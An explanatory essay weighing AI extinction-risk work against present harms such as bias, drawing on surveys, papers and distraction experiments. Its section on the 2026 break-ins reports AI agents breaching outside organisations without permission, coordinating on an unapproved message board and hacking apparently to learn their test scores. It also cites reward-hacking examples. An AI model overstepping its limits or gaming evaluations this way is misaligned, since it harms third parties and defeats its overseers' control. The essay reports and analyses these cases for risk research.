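The same is true of the problem of very small probabilities. If an outcome is valuable enough, even a minuscule chance of it outweighs a guaranteed good. Bostrom says one might conclude that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. A donor who reasons this way could end up giving everything to whoever describes the most valuable outcome, however implausible. Counting only present people limits the stakes, so a small enough probability makes the research a bad use of money, as the bottom row of the table shows.

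The probabilities in the middle of the table aren't especially small either. Removing 1% of a 1% risk lowers everyone's chance of dying by one in 10,000. Economists often calculate the value of a life from what people will pay for reductions of about that size, for instance by buying smoke alarms.

### Does the research reduce the risk?

Doubt about f is harder to answer than doubt about the size of the future, because nobody can measure how much a research project has reduced the chance of extinction. Researchers can show that a method makes an AI system behave better in a test, but they have to guess how much that matters for a much more capable system. Shulman and Thornley claim that their whole package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar, but they support it only with their judgement that it is plausible,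 and they give no data.

El Louadi rates the chance of progress on misaligned superintelligence as "near-zero" and says nobody can design rules for something that doesn't exist. But that objection applies less to AI agents that already break out of test environments.

A different worry is that companies won't use what researchers find. Jones compares the AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Shulman and Thornley add that the company that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release a dangerous system.

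Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed, but pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to.

Safety research might even increase the risk. For example, RLHF, which began partly as safety research, helped turn LLMs into chatbots that companies could sell. If such methods speed up the race more than they reduce the danger, f is negative and spending more increases the risk.

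The reply is that a government needs only a very small f, the fraction of the risk that the programme removes. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, the $10 billion programme passes the $10 million test if it removes more than about one part in 800,000 of the risk. Someone who rejects the programme on this ground must be almost certain that it would achieve nothing, or think that its harms would cancel its benefits. But to be more cost-effective than bed nets at the same probability, it would have to remove at least 0.25% of the risk, and it is reasonable to doubt that it would.

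The doubt also affects which work to fund. If competition between companies is the main obstacle, an agreement that binds all of them may achieve more than another technical paper. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international controls like those on nuclear weapons.

### What forecasters think

Estimates of p vary widely. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees before the meeting. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

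Most of these people had already decided to devote their careers to existential risk, so their median is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. Critics complained that many respondents belonged to the same intellectual circle, and some had read each other's papers for the event before they answered. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that such a future wouldn't necessarily be bad. Even this group's answers leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI.

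In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Jones, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the means were above 10%. These estimates are lower than the summit's figure but far above the 0.24% at which Jones's central budget falls to zero. Shulman and Thornley warn that researchers' answers to an earlier survey of this kind changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded.

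The groups also disagree about dates, but they define AGI differently. The median summit respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, where AGI meant AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047.

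The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, surveyed its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. These dates may be too late, because the institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

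Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains little of the disagreement about catastrophe. Summit respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Selection probably matters more, because people who think AI will kill everyone have a reason to work on preventing it, while skeptics usually work on something else. Forecasting methods also contribute to the disagreement. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened, and human extinction never has, whereas safety researchers start from how an AI system might escape control.

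Specialists and superforecasters in the institute's earlier forecasting tournament disagreed widely about the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, their estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. If research removes 1% of the risk, saving a life in the example costs about $130 million using the low estimate and $340 using the high one. An average of the forecasts would mostly reflect who took part in the tournament.

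### The break-ins of 2026

In November 2025, El Louadi's table of risks listed the current impact of misaligned superintelligence as "None observed". AI agents have now broken into real organisations' systems without permission, though still no one has observed a superintelligence.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR investigated separately and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack.

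Anthropic had similar failures. In July, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that three of the company's models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

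These events make it hard to call every kind of loss of control speculative. Large numbers of agents acted outside the limits their developers had intended, against people who had never agreed to take part. OpenAI took a week to find out. Melanie Mitchell fairly points out that engineers had turned off safeguards, but a safety plan also has to work when engineers make mistakes.

The agents' goal is just as important. METR concluded that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. Safety researchers have long described milder versions of this behaviour. Shulman and Thornley mention a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and a robot hand that used a camera angle to make people think it had grasped an object. They wrote that such tricks had mattered little so far because developers could shut the system down or change its rewards. The agents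 that attacked Hugging Face apparently didn't need to hate people, or even want to survive, to harm outsiders.

El Louadi also claimed that catastrophic failure rates had fallen by orders of magnitude every year. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute that suggest the opposite for at least one behaviour. In a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, an early version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on forbidden targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may simply have been better at hacking, but safety researchers worry about systems that become more capable without becoming more careful.

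The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were taking hacking tests, so breaking into computers was close to what their developers had asked them to do, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew about the break-ins. To cause extinction, an AI system would also have to keep control while people tried to stop it, and have a way to kill everyone. None of the break-ins tested whether an AI system could meet either requirement.

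The break-ins should raise someone's estimate of the risk only if they were more likely with a catastrophe coming than without one. Someone who starts at a 5% chance of catastrophe and thinks the break-ins were twice as likely if one is coming should move to about 9.5%. But Newport expects more hacking incidents even if no catastrophe is coming, and someone who thinks they are equally likely either way should stay at 5%.

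The break-ins may matter more for f than for p. They also weaken Littman's objection to early safety work, because researchers can now study agents that have escaped, try to reproduce the failure and check whether a new safeguard stops it. These tests can't show whether a safeguard would contain a superintelligence, but they can show which safeguards fail against today's agents.

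## The case that both concerns need much of the same research

Some researchers think there is largely no need to choose between reducing present harms and preventing extinction, because many of the same tools and institutions would help with both. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of "two seemingly separate communities of researchers and technologists" and proposed bridging them. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote that remark in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) and argue that the usual labels for the two communities are misleading.

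Overlap adds a term to the earlier formula for the net value of attention to catastrophic risk, v_A − d × v_B. If a share s of each unit spent on catastrophic risk also helps with present harms, the net value of that unit is

v_A − d × v_B + s × v_B

With v_A = 1, v_B = 3 and d = 0.5, work with no overlap causes a net harm of 0.5. If s is 0.4, the same work has a net benefit of 0.7. Partial overlap can therefore answer the charge of diversion, since research on present harms loses nothing once s is as large as d.

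But this overlap applies to research, not to publicity. A method for inspecting a neural network might help both a bank regulator and someone worried about deceptive AI. A newspaper story about extinction doesn't help the regulator do that work, even if, as some experiments suggest, it leaves readers just as worried about present harms.

### Four distinctions behind two labels

People often call present harms "near-term" and extinction "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone find that these words run together four different things:

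- how advanced the AI systems are
- how far into the future their effects reach
- how certain those effects are
- how extreme they are

Whether research is near-term or long-term is a matter of degree, and a project can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, someone who studies today's predictive policing software may fear that it will entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that their own research is on the lasting effects of systems that exist now or soon will, and that they chose this area mainly because few others worked on it.

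Prunkl and Whittlestone also think the labels make people argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni challenged Bostrom with survey data suggesting that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't need superintelligence to be close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the danger was important and tractable yet.

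The labels fit even worse in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face was near-term in nearly every respect, since it involved existing systems, had immediate effects and left detailed records. Yet people who fear loss of control cite it as evidence. Still, better labels wouldn't settle every disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept some tension between working on well-understood problems and working on extreme ones, though they think some research can do both. And some people believe the worst-off have the first claim on help, so they would put discrimination first however clearly the terms were defined.

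### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. Most writers on the subject have imagined what she calls a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources to make paper clips. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

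Her argument uses systems analysis, which researchers have applied to financial crises and climate tipping points. A fault in one system spreads to others that depend on it. Their failures overload more systems or worsen the original fault. Near a critical threshold, even a small shock can bring down the whole network.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers can get into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

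An invented example shows why gradual harms matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a severe shock, and society permanently fails to recover from one such shock in a thousand. The chance of permanent collapse within a century is about 1%. If distrust and poverty raise the failure rate to one in a hundred, that chance rises to nearly 10%, even though shocks are no more frequent. In that case, work to reduce distrust is also work on existential risk. But nobody has measured how much fraud or deepfakes affect a society's chance of recovery.

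To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid-19 did. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent, and Covid-19 did not cause a global collapse. Her scenario also needs a huge cyberattack and several wars to complete the collapse.

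She accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, and she does not say where the critical thresholds lie. Her argument therefore gives people who fear extinction a good reason to care about harms that weaken power grids, elections or trust in evidence, but much less reason to care about a biased tumour detector. The harm to patients whose tumours it misses is still enough reason to fix the detector.

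Kasirzadeh also thinks the two kinds of catastrophe need different institutions. To prevent a decisive catastrophe, she suggests central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For an accumulative one, she wants a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

### What the two communities study

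If the two concerns share much of the same research, published papers should reflect that overlap. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed papers to test the common assumption that AI safety is mainly about extinction. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment.

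The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by looking for work related to 11 influential papers. They then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't state a clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow field, which left 383.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong training labels or corrupted pictures, which can make an image classifier fail. Other groups dealt with poor monitoring, badly specified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration by learning agents, deliberate attacks and changing data. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included papers on systems that tamper with their own rewards and the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the kind of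 engineering that makes aircraft and medicines safe, and that people can contribute to it without fearing extinction.

The review's search terms made this result likely, because "robust" is a standard word in papers on noisy data. The review also left out most preprints and the online forums where many people who fear extinction publish. It is good evidence that safety research is broad, but it doesn't show that people who fear extinction do the same work as people who study discrimination.

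Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrower definition of safety research, counting only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Only 11.3% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers, and none of the safety papers named Black communities.

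Few of the safety papers dealt directly with catastrophe either. Only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. About 72% were about interpretability (studying how a model works inside), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training.

These figures give mixed support to the view that both concerns need much of the same research. Most of the safety researchers were developing general techniques that could also be used against discrimination. But 94% of their papers relied on automated measurements and only about 1% studied people, so few of the papers could show that a technique helps anyone who suffers discrimination. The figures are also based on abstracts, which may not mention every use of a method. Silva and Oduro did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm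 to people.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship records to look for the divide between AI safety and ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 11,831 using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used an LLM to remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

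They classed 2,874 papers as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed. The pure safety papers matched only safety keywords. They used the same keywords to score each author, then mapped the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. On this map, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same community.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how closely co-authorship links the two communities. Within five co-author steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the community labels at random. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so the network depends on a few prolific authors regardless of who belongs to which community.

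The 83.1% figure probably also exaggerates the divide. Co-authors are all assigned their paper's keywords, so they tend to get similar labels even if nobody chooses colleagues by community. Shuffling the labels afterwards doesn't correct for this. Roytburg and Miller also classed 51% of the authors on the map as mixed, which doesn't suggest two fully separate groups.

The study covers only conference papers, and co-authorship doesn't show whether people read and use each other's work. Its "safety" community is also very broad. Silva and Oduro found their own classification narrower, because Roytburg and Miller also count work on robustness and explainability as safety. The study therefore doesn't measure how separate people who fear extinction are from people who study discrimination. Some separation is likely, but their research could still overlap a lot, since two groups can work on the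 same problem without meeting.

### Three areas that serve both aims

Interpretability is the clearest technical example of research that both concerns need. Suppose a bank's model denies loans to people from certain postcodes, and a regulator suspects that it uses postcode as a stand-in for race. Researchers can look for a pattern inside the model that tracks race, change that pattern and see whether the decisions change. They could use the same procedure to find out whether an AI agent detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

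The rest of the work differs because a rejected borrower needs an explanation she can understand and challenge, whereas a safety researcher may have to find a model's hidden goal without knowing what it looks like. Of the 4,226 ethics papers Silva and Oduro identified, only 31 were mainly about explanations for the people affected, so neither community is doing much of the research that would help the borrower.

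Independent audits for the two concerns overlap more in the conditions auditors need than in the tests they run. An auditor checking a welfare agency's fraud detector needs records of real decisions, while one checking an AI agent for hacking ability may need a version with its safeguards switched off. But both need a right of access that the company can't withdraw when it dislikes the results, payment that doesn't depend on the verdict, and freedom to publish. A law that guaranteed these conditions would help both. Auditors could do much more on either subject, since only 4.9% of the ethics papers and 0.4% of the safety papers used evidence from audits.

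Roytburg and Miller suggest testing for both kinds of harm at once. A model would have to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and treat different groups fairly. This would work only if the model had to pass both parts. If developers could average the scores, a high security score could make up for a low fairness score.

Both communities need an incident reporting system with a duty to report, a deadline, rules for preserving records and an office that compares reports from different companies. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. An office that received reports from both companies might have connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents sooner. The regulators in Kasirzadeh's proposed network would need similar reports to notice that small failures were adding up.

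However, a reporting system designed for dramatic events would miss a lot of discrimination. If hiring software accepts 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women, a rejected woman can't tell from her own case that anything went wrong. Someone has to compare men's and women's acceptance rates across thousands of applicants. A system that serves both aims therefore needs regular statistics as well as accident reports.

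People can support such measures for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, one senator might vote for incident reporting to catch biased employers, and another because he fears losing control of AI. Stix and Maas say in their summary of the proposal in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) that people who work on AI policy urgently need to address or bypass their unnecessary divisions.

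Stix and Maas call such agreements a stopgap, best suited to urgent problems when people are unlikely to settle their deeper disagreement soon. They warn that a vague agreement, such as one that developers should act responsibly, may have little effect on policy. Even a precise agreement can fail if people disagree over details. The two senators, for example, would still have to decide whether the reporting office should first hire statisticians or computer security experts.

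### Where the aims conflict

Cleaning training data and testing for dangerous capabilities compete for the same staff. Developers clean the data by removing slurs, stereotypes and private information before training, and they test the finished model by giving it tasks such as breaking into a server. Neither kind of work can replace much of the other, because a model can learn to hack from code that contains nothing offensive, and a model that can't hack may still give worse advice to women than to men. A company with 100 staff hours left before a release must decide how to divide them between the two.

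While cleaning the data, developers could also look for dangerous material, such as detailed instructions for making pathogens, but they would have to search for different documents. Cleaning can itself cause present harm. Silva and Oduro point to studies in which detoxification and toxicity filters harmed speakers of African American English. Those studies were published as ethics research, but safety teams need to know about the problem too.

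Legislators face a similar choice between rules triggered by a model's size and rules triggered by its use. A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train an LLM is

6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the main threshold of 10^26 in President Biden's revoked order. Training hiring software with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens takes about 200 million times fewer operations, so a rule based on size would not cover it even if it unfairly rejected thousands of people.

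A rule for hiring software would cover that program whatever its size. But rules based on use often take effect only when somebody deploys a system, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A legislature can pass both kinds of rule, so the conflict is mostly over which one gets written and enforced first. Companies have already made a similar choice in their safety frameworks. According to Silva and Oduro, most contain triggers for weapons, hacking and loss of control but not for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

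The conflict over open release is harder to settle by sharing resources. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run the model, examine it for bias or adapt it to a language that the company ignored. Silva and Oduro used open models to classify their papers, which makes their analysis easier to repeat. Smaller companies can also build on an open model instead of depending on a few rich ones.

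A company that openly releases a model can't take it back. If someone discovers that the model can help design a pathogen, the company can fix the version on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded, and those people can train away the safeguards. Open release can also increase present harms, since people who make deepfake pornography benefit from models that nobody can switch off.

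One compromise is to keep the most dangerous models closed but let approved outside researchers inspect them. This preserves much of the scrutiny but loses the competition and the freedom to adapt the model. Whether that loss is worth it depends on how likely a catastrophe is. People disagree about that, and Stix and Maas hoped such disagreements could be set aside.

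## Do warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

Even if both concerns needed the same research, publicity about extinction could still make people care less about present harms such as biased hiring software. Researchers have looked for this effect in experiments, web searches, grants and newspapers. Some of the most useful evidence comes from 2020, when COVID-19 suddenly gave people who worried about climate change a new worry.

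### What extinction headlines do to readers

In the most direct test, two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They showed each treatment group five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about AI as an existential threat, another only about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the tone the same across groups, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

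Study 1 questioned 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024. Study 2 questioned 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and Study 3 another 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Nobody could take part twice. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies, but their test of distraction rests on three ratings:

- **Capability:** how likely people think it is that AI will cause a harm or be capable of causing it.
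- **Likelihood:** how likely people think the harm is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the harm would be if it occurred.

Study 1 used only the capability rating. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this rating might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in Study 2 and used all three ratings in Study 3.

The extinction headlines raised the capability rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate risks, compared with reading nothing.

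| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

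A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce a few low P values by luck.

Six of the seven effects are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The one negative effect, from Study 2, is the critics' best evidence. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, and the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Study 3 had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one per category, and it did not reproduce the drop. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall in that sample was small. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

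The capability ratings suggest that the displacement rate for beliefs, d, is negative. In Study 1, the rating rose by 0.18 for immediate risks and 0.28 for existential risks, so d was about −0.6. The same calculation gives −0.5 for Study 3, although the rise for immediate risks in that study could be due to chance. The impact rating in Study 2, however, suggests that d is positive.

Participants in Study 3 also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. They gave the two kinds about the same score for impact, even though existential harms include the end of humanity. This suggests that they weren't using the scale to compare numbers of victims.

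### What five headlines can't show

The experiments randomly assigned participants to headlines, so they are good evidence about cause and effect. They are strong evidence against the idea that reading about human extinction immediately makes misinformation and privacy seem trivial. But participants read five headlines once and then answered questions. Months of coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

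The choice of control group also matters. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing shows whether worry about extinction reduces worry about other harms. But in a newspaper, a story about extinction often replaces another story, perhaps one about a wrongful arrest. To measure the effect of that replacement, a study would need to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms.

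Ratings also don't require participants to prioritize. They can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a committee with limited time has to choose which bills to consider. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes and recorded whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI. Those measures are closer to a real choice, but the article focuses on the ratings.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise count the experiments as evidence that such warnings don't distract individuals, but regard the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation as an open question. Hoes states the result more cautiously than the article's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at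 the expense of alertness to present problems.

At least one prominent critic, Arvind Narayanan, has given up the distraction argument. When the article appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought events had not borne out the argument, either for individual opinion or for the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

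### The evidence from 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald looked at a longer period. He works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety camp. Interest in existential risk had jumped that spring, with the release of GPT-4 and the public warnings that followed. Grunewald complained that people on both sides were making confident claims about distraction without checking them, so he collected five kinds of evidence on what happened after the jump.

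Grunewald began with policy. President Biden's order dealt with present harms as well as severe risks, and Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference since the spring. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November looked more like displacement, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald treated this as only weak evidence against his own conclusion. The organisers had said that bias and misinformation were best left to national governments and other international processes, and a summit is a natural place to discuss dangers that are necessarily global.

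His most ambitious evidence came from Google searches since January 2022. He used a causal model that amounts to

Y = b × X + c × G + u

Here Y is interest in a topic such as algorithmic bias, X is interest in existential risk from AI, G is interest in AI generally, and u is everything else that affects Y. He wanted to estimate b, the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in the other topic. He measured everything in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a quantity usually varies. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from its median week to about the 62nd percentile.

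Of his 14 estimates, ten had 95% intervals that included zero, among them those for algorithmic bias, Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute. The other four split evenly:

| Search topic | Estimated effect (b) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League (Buolamwini's organisation) | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

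Grunewald found that present harms had not lost attention, with copyright as a possible exception, though he noted that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. He did not list "AI ethics" as an exception, although its interval also lies just below zero. Searches for both topics were higher after the spring than before it, by 1.3 standard deviations for copyright and 1.0 for AI ethics. If extinction news reduced these searches, something else more than offset the reduction.

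The model includes general interest in AI because leaving it out could reverse the answer. Suppose extinction news really does reduce searches for algorithmic bias, with b equal to −0.2. Suppose also that each standard deviation of general interest in AI raises searches about extinction by 0.6 and searches about bias by 0.5. Someone who compared only those two kinds of search would find an effect of

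−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.1

Real displacement would then look like a small benefit, a problem statisticians call confounding. Grunewald adjusted for general interest in AI, but anything else that prompts both kinds of search would bias the result in the same way. For example, a documentary on all the dangers of AI would lead viewers to look up both extinction and the Algorithmic Justice League, without either search causing the other. General searches for AI also include those by people who want help with homework, so they are a poor measure of interest in its dangers.

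Grunewald's check of his own model is not very reassuring. Talk of existential risk must have led people to look up its best-known advocates, yet the model gave effects of only +0.1 for Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and −0.1 for Paul Christiano. The estimate for Bender, who rejects their whole way of thinking, was much larger. Journalists may have quoted her as a critic in stories about extinction, or the estimate may reflect a common cause. Grunewald accepted that the model was not accurate and called the search evidence weak. At best it gives the sign of d for each topic, because a standard deviation represents a very different number of searches for copyright than for Bender.

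People who campaign against present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during and after the wave of publicity as before it. Follower counts jumped for Meredith Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender. All three were publicly criticising the warnings at about that time, so some of their new followers may have been interested in the dispute rather than in present harms.

Grants for work on present harms did not stop either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. DAIR, Gebru's institute, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timetable. Grunewald conceded that foundations may take months to react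 to a change in public mood, so these grants rule out only the fastest and most severe displacement.

Finally, he considered a common retort, that nobody accuses people who fear climate catastrophe of distracting from overfishing or the loss of bird habitats. He found it weak because hardly any environmentalists care only about present damage, and the few who do make exactly this complaint. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths, so perhaps more people should complain. But he also cited Santosh Harish, an expert on air pollution, who thinks that rich countries turned to climate change after bringing dirty air under control, and that poor countries never forgot about air pollution. The comparison shows that whether one concern displaces another depends on the case, so it provides little evidence about AI.

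Grunewald thought the evidence as a whole gave some reason to believe that present harms had not lost attention or resources so far. He had also come to think the question was unimportant. He believed the two camps' underlying disagreement was about how large the risks are, and that settling it would end the argument over distraction.

He is right about the extreme cases. If catastrophe is practically impossible, any displacement is too much, and if there is a serious chance that everyone will die within a few decades, most people would accept a lot of it. But between these extremes, people who agree about the size of the risks can still disagree about the warnings because they expect different displacement rates.

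### Finite worry or finite attention?

Elke Weber developed a more general psychological theory in the 1990s to explain changes in environmental concern. According to her "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they start worrying about a new threat, they worry less about older ones. After the 2008 recession, for instance, researchers found that economic trouble had displaced concern about climate change. Applied to AI, the hypothesis predicts a positive d, since people who start to fear extinction should worry less about fraud or surveillance.

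The pandemic was a severe test of whether a new threat reduces concern about an existing one. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the country was still in a fairly strict lockdown. Three of the four measures of how serious people considered climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. People became slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

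The same researchers found that people tweeted much less about climate change during the pandemic, although they thought it no less serious. In about 124 million tweets from the UK, the share that included the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. In those months, 1.511% of the tweets included the word "covid".

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found much the same in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. Their co-author Weber originated the hypothesis, but they found limited evidence for it and suggest that there may be a finite pool of attention instead.

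The tweets also show that a small subject can lose much of its attention even when the displacement rate is low. The share of British tweets containing "covid" rose by about 1.5 percentage points from almost nothing, while the share containing "climate" fell by 0.08 points. That makes d about 0.05, or roughly one climate tweet lost for every 19 gained about COVID-19. But there had been so few climate tweets that this was more than half of them. Similarly, if talk of extinction grows enormously, it could take most of the attention given to a small subject, such as errors in welfare software, even if nearly all the attention it gains comes from elsewhere.

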